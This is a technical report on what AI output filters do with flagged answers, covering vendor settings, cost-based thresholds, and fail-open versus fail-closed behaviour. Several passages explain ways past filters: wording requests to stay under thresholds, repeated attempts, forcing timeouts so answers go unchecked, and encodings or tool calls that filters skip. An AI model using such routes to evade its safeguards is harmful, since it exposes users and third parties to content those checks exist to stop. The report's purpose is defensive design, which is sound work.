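# Choosing what an AI output filter does with a flagged answer: pass, redact, degrade, refuse or safe-complete

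## What happens after a filter flags an answer

An output filter checks what a language model (a program that writes text in reply to a request) has produced. It runs separately from the model, before or while the answer reaches a user or another program. Companies use output filters on chatbots, search assistants and customer-service tools to catch answers that leak personal data, make false claims, help with something dangerous, or are in a format the next program cannot read. When a filter flags an answer, the system can send it anyway, cut out part of it, replace it with a weaker answer, withhold it, or give the user only the safe part. Each of these outcomes is a *disposition*, and the choice among them affects how much harm gets through and how many useful answers people lose.

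### From the request to the user

Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes a typical sequence for a filtering service that companies can attach to their own AI applications. The service inspects the user's prompt, and the application sends the prompt, sometimes in a cleaned-up form, to the model. The service then acts as an output filter by inspecting the model's response, and the user receives either that response or a cleaned-up version of it.

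The filter's place among the other programs matters. Netresearch's *ADR-085* (2026), a design note for a language-model extension to the TYPO3 content-management system, describes a filter that was first put in the wrong place. The developers put it at the outermost point of the pipeline, beyond a component that stores responses for reuse. If a model repeated a secret such as an access key, the filter masked it for the caller, but the store kept the unmasked text for 24 hours, possibly on a shared server. A day after adopting the design, they moved the filter inside the storage layers so that it ran before responses were saved.

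Many chatbots also show an answer piece by piece while the model is still writing, which limits what a filter can do. The data company Redpanda sells a gateway that holds each batch of text until the filter allows it. If the filter blocks a later batch, the user gets a preset message in its place and the stream ends, but the earlier batches stay on the screen.

### The flag and the disposition

The *flag* is the filter's finding that an answer has a fault. The *disposition* is what the system does with the answer afterwards. People easily confuse the two because the filters most of them have seen flag an answer and replace it with an apology in a single step.

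Commercial products separate detecting a violation from acting on it. In Model Armor's blocking mode, the filter logs the violation and returns a verdict, and the program that called it has to stop the answer. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* shows a sample record from Amazon's filtering service in which the entry for violent content has "detected" set to true and "action" set to NONE. With that setting, the filter detects violence but lets the text through, so that an operator can study the filter's findings before letting it affect customers. Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* lists separate true-or-false fields for whether the filter detected personal data, whether it filtered the text and whether it redacted it.

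An operator can adjust the threshold for flagging an answer and the disposition, which is what the filter does with a flagged answer. The threshold is too low if the filter keeps flagging harmless answers. If the flags are right but users lose whole answers over a stray phone number, the threshold is fine and the disposition is too severe.

Thresholds also differ in what they measure. Google's levels express confidence, or how likely the text is to break a rule. For violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, Microsoft's Azure service instead lets operators set a level of severity, or how bad the content is. A filter may return high confidence for a mild insult and low confidence for a workable bomb recipe. To choose sensibly what to do with a flagged answer, an operator needs both confidence and severity, and must also consider how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

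A filter can flag an acceptable answer (a *false positive*) or fail to flag a faulty one (a *missed detection*). Lowering the threshold for flagging reduces missed detections but increases false positives. Google Cloud advises against using its most sensitive setting, which flags even a slight indication of a violation, for general content categories because it blocks too much harmless text.

When the filter flags an answer by mistake (a false positive), the user loses nothing if the system only logs the flag, a few words if it masks them, and the whole answer if it blocks. The choice among these actions doesn't change the harm from a missed detection, because the system sends any answer that isn't flagged.

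Filters miss some content because they never inspect it. Model Armor examines each response without the surrounding conversation, scans only the first 256 links, and does not decode text in schemes such as Base64, which writes data as a string of ordinary characters. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* (PII is personally identifiable information) warns that the Bedrock filter skips whatever the model writes into a tool call, a request for another program to do something. If the model passes a customer's email address to a tool that writes a file, the address appears in the file unmasked.

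### Five dispositions

Suppose a customer asks a hardware shop's chatbot how to clear a blocked sink. The draft answer recommends a plunger, then a drain snake, then a bottled drain cleaner, and ends with a tip to add bleach if the cleaner fails. The filter flags the tip because bleach gives off toxic gas when mixed with an acidic cleaner.

- To *pass* the answer is to deliver it unchanged, with or without a log entry or a warning. The customer reads the bleach tip.
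- To *redact* it is to remove or mask the faulty part and deliver the rest. The customer gets the three methods and no fourth.
- To *degrade* it is to deliver a deliberately less capable or less complete answer. A smaller model might reply with one general line about trying a plunger.
- To *refuse* is to withhold the whole answer. The customer reads that the assistant cannot help, and the sink stays blocked. (The usual word for a refusal that a filter imposes is a *block*.)
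- To *safe-complete* is to answer as much of the request as policy allows and leave out the harmful detail. The customer gets the three methods and a warning never to mix cleaning products.

Redaction and safe-completion can look alike on the screen. Redaction cuts existing text and leaves a gap, while in a safe-completion the model writes the answer to stay within the limit, which is why the warning about mixing can replace the tip. Because the model does this as it writes, developers mostly train safe-completion into the model itself, whereas a filter and the application around it usually carry out the other four actions.

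Besides these actions, a system can often have a model rewrite the flagged answer and then check the new version, or hold the answer until a person approves it. Both options delay the choice, because the system must still release the rewritten or reviewed answer in some form or withhold it.

### What can be wrong with an answer

The bleach tip is harmful content, the kind of fault most people associate with filters. An answer can fail in at least four other ways. It can have the wrong format, so that the receiving program misreads it or crashes. It can call for an action the system isn't allowed to take. It can make a claim the evidence doesn't support. It can also leak personal data, a password, the operator's hidden instructions to the model, or another customer's records.

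These faults are largely independent, and a filter for one will usually miss the rest. Nakrani's *Output Controls* (2026), a chapter of a self-published online book, illustrates this with a composite story from customer service. A support assistant returned its answers as structured records in JSON, a common text format with named fields, and one field set the application's next action. The team screened every record, but only for toxic language. Now and then the model put "offer_refund" in the action field after a question unrelated to refunds, and the application offered a refund that the company did not owe. The JSON was valid and the text was polite, so the toxicity filter flagged nothing.

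Nakrani's remedy is a chain of five checks in a fixed order: format, permitted actions, evidence, leaks, and harmful content. Deterministic, rule-based checks run first because they use fewer resources than checks that rely on a model's judgement. This way, the system doesn't make a moderation call on a malformed answer. The chapter reports no measurements, so the chain is best read as one practitioner's proposal.

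A made-up example shows how such a chain works. A customer asks an online shop how long she has to return a kettle. The model's draft gives her 60 days, but the returns policy the system retrieved allows 30. The draft also includes the name and email address of another customer who returned the same kettle, and its action field is set to "offer_refund". In this example, the answer continues down the chain after each correction.

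The format check comes first. In Nakrani's sample code the action field may hold only three values: show the answer, escalate to a person, or request a refund. "Offer_refund" is not among them, so the system returns the error to the model and asks again, up to a small number of retries. Suppose the second draft reads "request_refund" and supplies the order number, the amount and a citation, as the format requires. The check accepts it. (The verb is deliberate. The model can only ask for a refund, and a separate authorization step decides whether to grant it.)

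The second check compares the requested action with what the shop permits in this situation. The customer asked about a deadline, which doesn't justify a refund request, so the answer fails again even though its format is perfect. Nakrani would have the system try another correction, refuse, or hand the case to a person. Suppose the third draft only shows the answer.

The evidence check comes next and compares the answer's claims with the retrieved documents. A model usually has to judge whether a passage supports a claim, and it will sometimes judge wrongly. Nakrani therefore prefers to trim the answer and tell the user what is missing rather than refuse. In this case, the check removes the 60-day claim. The leak check then masks the other customer's name and address. If masking could not have removed the leak, the chain would have refused the whole answer. Moderation comes last and finds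 nothing harmful. If it had, the chain would have returned a safe-completion.

The customer receives a safe answer that is almost useless to her, because she only wanted to know the deadline. The retrieved policy contained the correct deadline, so rewriting the answer would have served her better than redacting it. An action that generally suits a type of fault can still be wrong for a particular answer, depending on how much of the answer's value was in the faulty part.

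A corrected answer may also skip the remaining checks. In Nakrani's sample code, each failed check returns its decision immediately, and the checks below it don't run. If an answer contained a wrong deadline and a stranger's email address, the deadline would be removed but the address would still go out, unless the calling program ran the trimmed text through the chain again. Netresearch's pipeline avoids this problem by continuing to screen the answer after a redaction, so a later filter can still deny it.

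Off-the-shelf filters catch only some of these problems. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists filters for harmful content, forbidden topics, particular words, sensitive information and claims not supported by a source, plus a check of answers against logical rules. It lists no filter for malformed output or unauthorized actions, so an application that acts on the model's output needs its own. For actions, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends putting the check right next to the tool that carries out the action, and pausing for a person's approval before steps such as cancelling an order.

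### How products name the choices

The field has no common vocabulary for the actions a filter can take. Nakrani's chapter on outputs lists pass, redact, revise, refuse and escalate. *From Prose to Policy*, also by Nakrani and in the same book, sorts requests into allowed, disallowed, restricted, escalated and logged. Netresearch lists allow, redact, retry, require approval and deny.

The table below lists the terms used by five widely available products. Two are toolkits for programmers. Guardrails AI is a library of checks, and its *Error and Remediation* lists seven actions for a failed check. The OpenAI Agents SDK is for building agents, which are systems in which a model acts by calling tools. OpenAI's *Guardrails* explains the SDK's central term, "tripwire", as a signal from a check that stops the run with an error. Azure AI Content Safety supplies the classifiers behind the guardrails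 in Microsoft's Foundry platform, and its row uses Foundry's terms.

| Product | Deliver unchanged | Remove a part | Withhold | Other | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Detect | Mask (sensitive information only) | Block | none listed | AWS |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Annotate | none listed | Annotate and block | none listed | Microsoft |
| Google Model Armor | Inspect only | De-identify (sensitive data only) | Inspect and block | none listed | Google Cloud |
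| Guardrails AI | Noop | Fix, filter | Refrain, exception | Reask, fix_reask | Guardrails AI |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | No tripwire; "allow" for tools | none built in | Tripwire; "rejectContent" or "throwException" for tools | Human approval | OpenAI |

Similar names can refer to different behaviour. The "redact_output" check in OpenAI's sample code looks for secret keys in what a tool returns. When it finds one, it replaces the entire output with a short message, which this report counts as a refusal. Guardrails AI's *OnFail Actions* shows what each of its seven actions does with the same faulty output, "damn you!". "Fix" delivers "you!", "refrain" delivers nothing, and "noop" delivers the output unchanged and logs the failure.

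The menus also limit how a designer can handle a given fault. If a model's answer contains an email address, Bedrock can replace it with the label {EMAIL} and deliver the rest. Microsoft describes Azure's filter for personal data as either annotating the output or blocking all of it. Google gives the example of a model that summarizes web pages and includes one link to a known phishing site. Model Armor blocks the entire response, including the summary.

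No product in the table lists an action called degrade or safe-complete. A safe-completion has to come from a model that can write one, so a filter can at most send a request for one. Degrading requires a second, weaker answer, which the application's developers have to arrange. One way to do this is to follow Guardrails AI's advice for complicated cases, which is to have the failed check raise an exception and to write code that routes the request according to which check failed.

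## From severity to a decision

A rule for deciding what to do with a flagged answer usually starts from *severity*, or how bad the harm would be if the user received the flagged content and used it. The rule also needs to account for the chance that the filter is wrong and for what people lose when the system withholds a good answer.

### How filters grade severity

Azure's scale for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm runs from 0 to 7, according to Microsoft's *Harm categories*. An application can merge neighbouring levels into four, which the Foundry platform labels safe, low, medium and high. For example, "I hate you" is low, a sentence urging the reader to shoot a stranger in another city, with a reason why the police won't catch him, is medium, and a plan to bomb a hospital is high.

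The filter flags everything at or above the severity level the operator sets, so a threshold of low flags the most. Microsoft's table of settings wrongly labels low the "least restrictive" and high the "most restrictive", so an operator who relied on those labels would get the opposite of what they wanted. Microsoft's *Enum "AOAI Policy Harms Severity"* correctly calls low the strictest.

Microsoft intends the severity level to show how serious the consequences of displaying the content would be, but most of the definitions describe how graphic the text is and whether it endorses what it describes. In the self-harm category, detailed instructions for suicide are at level 6 and praise of suicide is at level 7, although the instructions could easily do more damage to a person in danger. The scale also doesn't measure how likely the harm is.

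OpenAI's researchers built likelihood into theirs. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, had a reasoning model grade answers without showing it the company's content policy. The model identified the main type of harm, considered how likely it was and how bad it would be, and then gave a single grade:

- *Negligible*: the worst case is mild, or harm is extremely unlikely.
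- *Low*: the worst case is moderate, but unlikely.
- *Moderate*: the worst case is moderate, and its likelihood is more than trivial.
- *High*: the worst case is severe, or moderate or severe harm is very likely.

These descriptions are rough, and they overlap where a designer most needs them to be clear. An answer with a minute chance of contributing to a catastrophe fits both "negligible" and "high". The researchers used the scale to compare how bad the failures of differently trained models were, where an occasional ambiguous case matters little. A filter deciding what to do with that answer would need separate numbers for the likelihood of harm and the severity of the worst case.

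### Grading the request or the answer

A system can grade the severity of the user's request, the model's answer, or both. Grading the request is faster because the system can act before the model writes anything, but it only works if the request's severity predicts the answer's. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) measured how well one predicts the other in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*.

The three Microsoft researchers asked trained annotators to write 1,250 short English prompts covering Azure's four categories and four levels. The researchers sent each prompt to GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 with content filtering switched off. Annotators then graded every prompt and every answer independently.

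The answer was less severe than the prompt in 61% of the pairs, equally severe in 36% and more severe in 3%. Most of the equally severe pairs were harmless prompts with harmless answers. Of the 854 prompts with some harmful content, 89% got a less severe answer. A harmful request is therefore weak evidence of a harmful answer, at least with models trained to decline such requests or soften their answers.

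A system that refused every request the annotators graded above safe would have stopped 109 harmful answers and 745 safe ones. Some of those 745 were already refusals, so users would have lost fewer than 745 useful answers. The system would also have let through 32 harmful answers to requests graded safe.

Those 32 account for most of the 40 pairs in which the answer was more severe than the prompt. In one of them, the prompt stated that the thumbscrew was a torture instrument from early modern Europe. The model explained how it crushed the fingers, and the annotators graded the answer medium for violence. A history teacher is unlikely to want a filter to block that answer. Of the 32 answers, 29 were graded low and none high. All seven high-severity answers in the study followed prompts that already contained something harmful. Checking the prompt may therefore help with the worst answers,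 though seven cases are too few to rely on.

It makes sense to grade the answer because that is what the user can act on, but automatic graders are much less accurate on answers than on prompts. Hu and colleagues built a grader on GPT-5 from Azure's public definitions. On prompts, 82% of its flags were correct and it caught 92% of the harmful content. On answers, only 23% of its flags were correct and it caught 48%. A grader built on DeepSeek V3.1 also did far worse on answers. Harmful answers were rarer than harmful prompts, which explains part of the drop in correct flags but not why the GPT-5 grader missed about half of the harmful answers. Educational or explanatory wording contributed to nearly half of the errors on answers.

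The researchers repeated the exercise with 600 public prompts and six models, and answers were more severe than prompts in about 6% of cases. This adds little evidence, because the GPT-5 grader supplied the labels. The main study also covers only single exchanges in English, with prompts that people wrote for the study. It supports grading the answer and treating the request as additional evidence, but nobody has compared the two designs directly on ordinary traffic.

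### The cost of each choice

The following rule, derived for this report, combines the severity of an answer with the chance that the filter is right about it. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is harmful, *H* the loss from delivering a harmful answer, and *B* the loss from withholding a good one.

Passing the answer costs pH on average, since it does damage only if the answer is harmful. Refusing costs (1−p)B, since the user loses something only if the answer was good. Refusing is therefore cheaper than passing when

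p > B/(B + H).

The threshold for refusing depends only on the ratio of H to B. If releasing a harmful answer is ten times as bad as losing a good one, the system should refuse when the probability of harm is above 1/11, or about 9%, even though an answer just above that threshold is probably fine.

Redacting, degrading and safe-completing are partial dispositions. Each leaves some of the harm in place and destroys some of the value. Let *r* be the fraction of the harm that remains (the residual harm) and *u* the fraction of a good answer's value that the user loses (the lost value). A partial disposition costs

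prH + (1−p)uB.

Suppose masking part of an answer leaves 20% of the harm (r = 0.2) and destroys 30% of the value (u = 0.3), and let B = 1. The table gives the average loss from each choice, with the lowest in italics.

| Chance of harm (p) | Cost of harm (H) | Pass | Partial | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | *0.10* | 0.32 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 10 | 1.00 | *0.47* | 0.90 |
| 50% | 10 | 5.00 | 1.15 | *0.50* |
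| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.00 | *0.50* | 1.00 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10.00 | 2.30 | *0.99* |

When H is 10, the partial disposition has the lowest expected loss if p is between about 3.6% and 25.9%. The system should pass the answer below that range and refuse above it. When H is 1,000, the range is about 0.04% to 0.35%. At a 1% chance of harm, the system should therefore pass an answer whose potential harm is mild (H = 10) but refuse one whose potential harm is severe (H = 1,000).

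Those limits come from comparing the partial disposition with each of the alternatives. It beats passing when the odds of harm, p/(1−p), are above uB/((1−r)H). It beats refusing when the odds are below (1−u)B/(rH). There are odds that satisfy both conditions only if

u/(1−r) < (1−u)/r,

which simplifies to r + u < 1. H and B cancel out. If masking leaves 60% of the harm and destroys half the value, it is never the cheapest choice, however mild or severe the harm.

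To see why, imagine a system that delivers a random 60% of flagged answers and refuses the rest. It leaves 60% of the harm and destroys 40% of the value, so its r and u add up to 1. Such a system can never do better than the better of always passing and always refusing. A redaction with r + u above 1 does worse than random delivery. If r + u is below 1, the redaction removes a larger share of the harm than of the value, and a partial disposition is worth having only when it does this.

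To use the rule, an operator can assign an H to each severity level and estimate r and u by testing each partial disposition on a sample of flagged answers. The estimates will differ between faults. Masking a stray email address may leave almost no harm and remove nothing the reader needs, while masking one quantity in a dangerous recipe may not help much if the reader can find it elsewhere.

### Earlier versions of the idea

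Engineers worked out much of this for machines that read printed characters. When a machine cannot make out a smudged letter, it can guess or reject the letter and leave it for someone else. Chow (1957) assigned separate weights to misreading a character, rejecting it and reading it correctly, and looked for the system with the lowest average penalty. Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), gives the best rule for rejecting and relates the error rate to the rejection rate. In Dalitz's version of the rule, from *kNN Confidence and Rejection*, the machine rejects a pattern when every possible reading has a probability below 1−t, where t is a chosen threshold. If a mistake carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection carries a penalty of t, this means rejecting whenever the probability that the best guess is wrong exceeds t.

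The partial disposition is closer to Chow's rejection than refusing is. Passing treats the answer as good and refusing treats it as harmful, so both are guesses, while the partial disposition accepts a smaller loss in either case. If H and B are both 1 and r and u both equal t, its loss is exactly t whether or not the answer is harmful, like the loss from a rejection in Chow's problem. The condition r + u < 1 then becomes t < 1/2. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) gives the same upper limit for the loss from abstaining when there are two classes. Above that limit, the better guess never has a higher expected loss than abstaining.

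Lawyers reached a similar position when considering what social media companies should do with posts that break their rules. Goldman (2021), in *Content Moderation Remedies*, argues that companies and legislators focus too much on whether to leave a post up or take it down. In 2019, a video of the American politician Nancy Pelosi was slowed down to make her seem drunk. Twitter left it up, YouTube removed it, and Facebook kept it but warned users who tried to share it that fact-checkers had reported on it.

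Goldman, a law professor, lists seven unranked factors for choosing a remedy: how severe the violation is; how confident the service is that it happened; whether the service can apply the remedy consistently to large numbers of posts; whether the community can correct itself; how the remedy affects other people; whether it keeps users while discouraging repeat offences; and whether it will bring further penalties elsewhere, such as the loss of a job.

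Severity corresponds to H in the cost rule and confidence to p. Goldman imagines severity on a scale from 0 to 100, with a point above which the service removes the content automatically. His standard example of such content is child sexual abuse material. Below that point, the remedy should become harsher as severity rises. When a service suspects a violation but can't prove it, Goldman suggests a milder remedy such as a warning label, which limits the damage if the suspicion is wrong and leaves time for more facts to emerge.

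The arithmetic supports that advice only for moderate harms. With H at 1,000, a 1% suspicion is enough to make refusal the choice with the lowest expected loss, so low confidence doesn't justify leniency when the harm is great enough. Acting later is also less useful for a chatbot than for a social media company, which can label a post today and remove it tomorrow. By then, a chatbot's user may already have read and copied the answer.

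Goldman's third factor, scale and consistency, applies to filters with little change. He estimates that if a moderator spends a minute on each post, taking ten more seconds to choose from a menu of remedies adds over 15% to the work. Software chooses faster, but each extra disposition must be tested, and two people who ask nearly the same question may get different treatment because their answers scored just above and just below a threshold. A review on the legal site Jotwell of Goldman's article raises the same worry about the law, noting that readers who value certainty may think the drawbacks of a wide choice of remedies outweigh its benefits.

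### Where the rule fails

The rule treats p as a known probability. A filter's score can be used as a probability only if it is *calibrated*, meaning that about one in five of the answers scored at 20% is harmful. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule needs exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule stops being optimal when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class, which worked better on remote-sensing images. The operator of an output filter could similarly set a separate threshold for each kind of fault, using labelled answers from the application itself.

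Those thresholds go out of date when the traffic changes. In the paired study, 23% of the GPT-5 grader's flags on answers were correct. If p is 23% and H is 10, the rule favours a partial disposition. But the researchers had deliberately included many harmful prompts. If harmful content in the answers were ten times rarer and the grader made errors at the same rates, only about 3% of its flags would be correct, and the rule would favour passing the flagged answers.

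Attackers also change p on purpose. Yuan and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3 model for the electrical details of igniting a pyrotechnic charge remotely, using two slightly different wordings. The model gave the details when the request read like a technical exercise and refused when the purpose looked more suspicious. A threshold that operators set on ordinary traffic will be too lenient for people who word their requests to stay under it.

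Users can also keep trying. If a filter misses 5% of harmful answers and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. The rule evaluates each answer separately, so it doesn't account for repeated attempts or for a user who combines the harmless-looking parts of several partial answers.

H is hard to estimate for catastrophic harms. When H is very large, the threshold for refusing is close to B/H. Nobody can say whether helping someone make a dangerous pathogen is a thousand or a billion times as bad as withholding a good biology answer, so the threshold could be anywhere from one in a thousand to one in a billion. No filter can measure a probability of one in a billion, and there are no labelled examples to check such an estimate against. A developer may instead restrict a broad area around the danger, as Anthropic does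 with its safety margin in biology.

Finally, the rule adds up losses that fall on different people. If a chatbot reveals a stranger's address, the stranger bears H, and the person who asked may be pleased. If it refuses, the person who asked bears B. The company that sets the threshold bears neither directly and may care mostly about complaints and lawsuits. Goldman makes this point about social media companies. He thinks they are poorly placed to judge what particular victims or the wider public need, and will put their own interests first when those needs conflict. Adding the losses together assumes that a large enough convenience for many users can outweigh a serious injury to one outsider, and a designer may reasonably reject that assumption.

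Refusing can also hurt the person who asked, even when the draft answer was harmful. Nakrani describes a bare refusal to someone in crisis as both useless and harmful, and would have the system give a safe answer that says where to find help. If refusing does harm C when the draft was harmful, the threshold for refusing rather than passing rises to B/(B + H − C). Once C reaches H, refusing is no better than passing at any p, and the designer needs a disposition that helps the person more.

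### Setting a ceiling on harm

Designers who can't say how much value would justify a given harm often set a limit on harm instead, then deliver as much value as they can within it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes the equivalent for classifiers, which Pietraszek proposed in 2005 because it is often hard to assign a penalty to a rejection. The classifier handles as many cases as possible while keeping its error rate on those cases at or below a target. Designers can also limit the number of rejections, which makes sense where a team of human reviewers can only handle so many.

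Suppose a filter flags 1,000 answers, of which 800 have a 1% chance of being harmful and 200 have a 20% chance. Passing all of them would deliver 48 harmful answers on average, but the operator's ceiling is the equivalent of 16. Passing only the 800 delivers 8 on average. Masking the other 200, with r at 0.2 as before, leaves harm equivalent to another 8, so the total meets the ceiling. Users lose 30% of the value of the 160 good answers expected among those 200. Refusing the 200 would be safer, but users would lose all of that value.

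The cost rule gives the same choices for these answers when H is 10, so a ceiling on the rate of harm implies a value for H even if nobody has written one down. The ceiling is more practical because an operator can check it against a sample of delivered answers, with no need to settle whether H should be 10 or 12, which nobody can check. Experiments on rewriting flagged answers have measured harm against such a ceiling.

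A ceiling on harmful answers still depends on someone recognizing them in the sample, and the graders in the paired study missed at least half. The operator also needs to test the ceiling against deliberate attacks, because a system can stay under it on ordinary traffic and fail badly against a determined user. A single ceiling would count an insult and a workable weapon design as one harmful answer each, so the operator needs a stricter ceiling for each higher level of severity.

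Someone also has to be responsible for these numbers. Nakrani recommends a written policy that names an owner for the rules and sets a disposition for each category of request. When two rules conflict, safety takes precedence over helpfulness, and in a tie the more restrictive disposition applies. Every response carries the version number of the policy in force, so if the company later decides that a limit was too loose, it can look up which answers went out under it.

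## Pass: letting an answer through, checked or not

Most answers pass because the filter finds nothing wrong with them. Some flagged answers also pass because the operator wants that kind of flag only logged or shown to the user as a label. Others pass because the filter failed or because the user had already read the text when the check finished. Operators choose some of these outcomes and get others from default settings.

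### Delivering a flagged answer

An operator who lets a flagged answer through can deliver it silently, log the flag, or show the user a label. A log lets the operator check later how often the filter was right, but it doesn't protect the person who reads the answer. A label lets the reader deal with the fault. For example, Azure has a filter that recognizes code copied from public repositories. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* advises developers who use this filter in annotate-only mode to display the original's web address alongside the code, which lets a programmer check the licence.

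A label does little when the person harmed isn't the reader. A warning that an answer contains a stranger's home address doesn't help the stranger. Under the cost rule, a label keeps almost all of the answer's value, but the remaining harm depends on whether readers heed it. They will start ignoring labels if most are wrong, which is likely when faults are rare.

### Thresholds when faults are rare

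Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter flags 90% of the harmful answers and 2% of the good ones. Out of 100,000 answers, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 1,998 of the 99,900 good ones. Only 90 of the 2,088 flags are correct, or about 1 in 23.

The error rates are low, but good answers outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so the 2% of good answers that the filter flags by mistake make up nearly all the flags. A flagged answer has only about a 4% chance of being harmful. With H at 10 and B at 1, that chance would have to be above 9% for refusing to do less damage on average than passing, so it is better to pass the flagged answers than to refuse them.

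The table compares three thresholds for an imaginary filter on the same 100,000 answers.

| Threshold for flagging | Harmful answers flagged | Good answers flagged | Flags that are right | Harmful answers delivered unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 200 | 26% | 30 |
| Middle | 90 | 1,998 | 4.3% | 10 |
| Low | 97 | 7,992 | 1.2% | 3 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 20 more harmful answers and flags about 1,800 more good ones, or 90 for each extra harmful answer caught. Lowering it from middle to low flags about 856 more good answers for each extra harmful one caught. If the system refuses everything it flags, the low threshold is worth using only when H is more than 856 times B.

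That figure changes if the system uses a milder disposition and masks only part of each flagged answer. With r at 0.2 and u at 0.3 as before, the low threshold is worth using once H is above about 321 times B. An operator should therefore choose the threshold and the disposition together, because flagging more answers is easier to justify when the filter only masks them.

Operators who don't choose a setting get the supplier's default. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* gives medium severity as Azure's default threshold, so content graded low passes. Amazon's setting is the filter's strength, so a higher setting blocks more. AWS explains that at high strength the filter blocks content even when its confidence is low.

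LiteLLM, a gateway that connects applications to many models, can run Amazon's checks and compare their scores with a threshold. According to LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails*, scores run from 0 to 1, and the gateway blocks at 0.5 or above unless the operator changes the threshold. If the score were a probability of harm, 0.5 would be the right threshold for refusal only if letting a harmful answer through were exactly as bad as blocking a good one. But LiteLLM's sample record labels it a severity score, so an operator would need to test it before treating it as a probability.

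### Measuring a filter before it acts

An operator can test a filter in detect-only mode, where it records its findings but lets every answer through. AWS recommends this mode for comparing different filter strengths and combinations.

In the example above, a trial on 100,000 answers would produce 2,088 flags. People could review a few hundred of them and get a fair estimate of how many are right. They would learn much less about missed detections, because the 97,912 unflagged answers contain only 10 harmful ones. A reviewer who read 1,000 unflagged answers would probably find none. To measure misses, the operator has to test the filter on answers already known to be harmful. Otherwise the misses stay hidden, like the harmful answers that a filter never flagged in a Microsoft test of rewriting.

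A trial on live traffic also delivers to users everything the filter would have stopped. Here that means 90 harmful answers, which may be acceptable if they are insults but not if they are instructions that could kill someone. For severe faults, an operator can test the filter on stored or staged answers, or run it in detect-only mode behind an older filter that still blocks.

The older filter has to stay on, but the settings can make that difficult. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes two ways to attach Google's filter to its Gemini models. Floor settings apply to every request in a project, while a template applies to one request and overrides the floor settings. When a request carries a template, the platform also ignores Gemini's own safety filters. An operator who attaches an inspect-only template to try out a new filter could therefore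 switch off the existing blocking for those requests.

The two also have different defaults. The command for turning on floor settings starts them in inspect-only mode, whereas a template blocks unless the operator specifies otherwise, according to Google Cloud's reference for programmers. An operator who only turned on floor settings would have violations logged but not blocked.

An operator has to repeat the trial when the traffic changes or the supplier changes the filter. AWS's *Build safe generative AI applications like a Pro* calls for almost continuous refinement. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* says AWS periodically replaces the models behind its filters without any action by the customer, and advises customers to keep testing.

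### When the filter breaks

A filter can crash, time out or lose its connection, leaving the system with an answer and no verdict on it. The system *fails open* if it delivers the answer unchecked and *fails closed* if it withholds the answer.

Azure fails open. Microsoft warns that if the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request still completes without filtering. The response has the usual success code, and the only sign of trouble is the error message "The contents are not filtered" in the filter results field. An application that doesn't look for this message will treat an unchecked answer as if it had passed the filter.

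How Google handles a failed Model Armor check depends on the product. On the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, Google Cloud skips the check and carries on if the filter is unreachable, has an internal error or doesn't operate in that region. *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide from the testing-tool maker Promptfoo, notes that an answer without a block signal therefore doesn't prove that any screening took place, and recommends logging skipped checks separately from clean results. Google's beta interface for its Discovery Engine assistant lets the operator choose what happens when Model Armor fails, and it fails closed by default, according to Google Cloud's *Discovery Engine V1BETA API*.

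AWS's *Best practices for using Amazon Bedrock policies* warns that a malformed identifier for a guardrail, Amazon's filter, makes every Bedrock call in the targeted organization fail. AWS's *Using resource-based policies for guardrails* says that when a company enforces a guardrail, callers without permission to use it also get an error. Both are configuration failures, so they don't establish how Bedrock behaves during a filter outage.

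A program that calls Amazon's filter separately can make the choice itself. MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting applications, offers a gateway that by default waits five seconds for the filter's result and rejects the request if none arrives. The operator can set it to let traffic through unmoderated instead. LiteLLM's gateway blocks the request if Amazon's check for personal data returns a truncated result.

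The cost rule gives a starting point for choosing between failing open and failing closed. Without a verdict, the chance that an answer is harmful is the base rate. If that is 1 in 1,000, failing closed withholds 999 good answers for each harmful one it stops, so it has the lower expected loss only if H is more than 999 times B. By this rule, a filter for rude language should fail open and a filter for weapon instructions should fail closed.

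The base rate of harmful answers understates the risk of failing open if users can make the filter fail. Azure delivers an unfiltered answer when the filter runs out of time, so anyone who found a way to slow the filter down, perhaps by asking for a very long answer, could choose which answers go unchecked. Answers whose checks time out would then be harmful far more often than 1 in 1,000. An operator who fails open during ordinary outages could still fail closed for a user whose requests keep timing out.

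Leak filters should fail closed when the model can read passwords or other customers' records, because nobody can take back a leaked secret. A chatbot that can read only a public product catalogue has much less to leak, so its filter can fail open. Checks on format and actions should also fail closed. They are mostly simple rules that can run inside the application, so they seldom go down, and waiting ten minutes for a refund to be approved does the customer little harm.

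How long the failure lasts also matters. A crashed filter usually recovers, but a wrong setting stays wrong until somebody notices it, which they are unlikely to do while answers keep arriving. Failing closed makes the mistake obvious at once. Google partly follows this logic, since a missing template makes the request fail while a brief loss of connection doesn't. Its treatment of regions is harder to defend, because an application in a region without Model Armor runs unscreened for as long as it stays there.

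If a filter fails closed when a setting is wrong, one typing error can stop every application in a company. AWS advises attaching a new policy to a few accounts first. When the main filter doesn't respond, an operator can run a simple backup check, such as a search for forbidden words and strings that look like access keys, instead of blocking every answer or passing them all unchecked.

### Showing text before the check ends

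A system that streams its answers can deliver text the filter hasn't checked yet. Suppose a model writes a 400-word answer at 20 words a second, and each check takes half a second. The system can hold the full answer until the check is done, check it in chunks of 40 words, or stream it while the filter runs.

| Method | Wait for the first words | What the user may see | What the system can still do |
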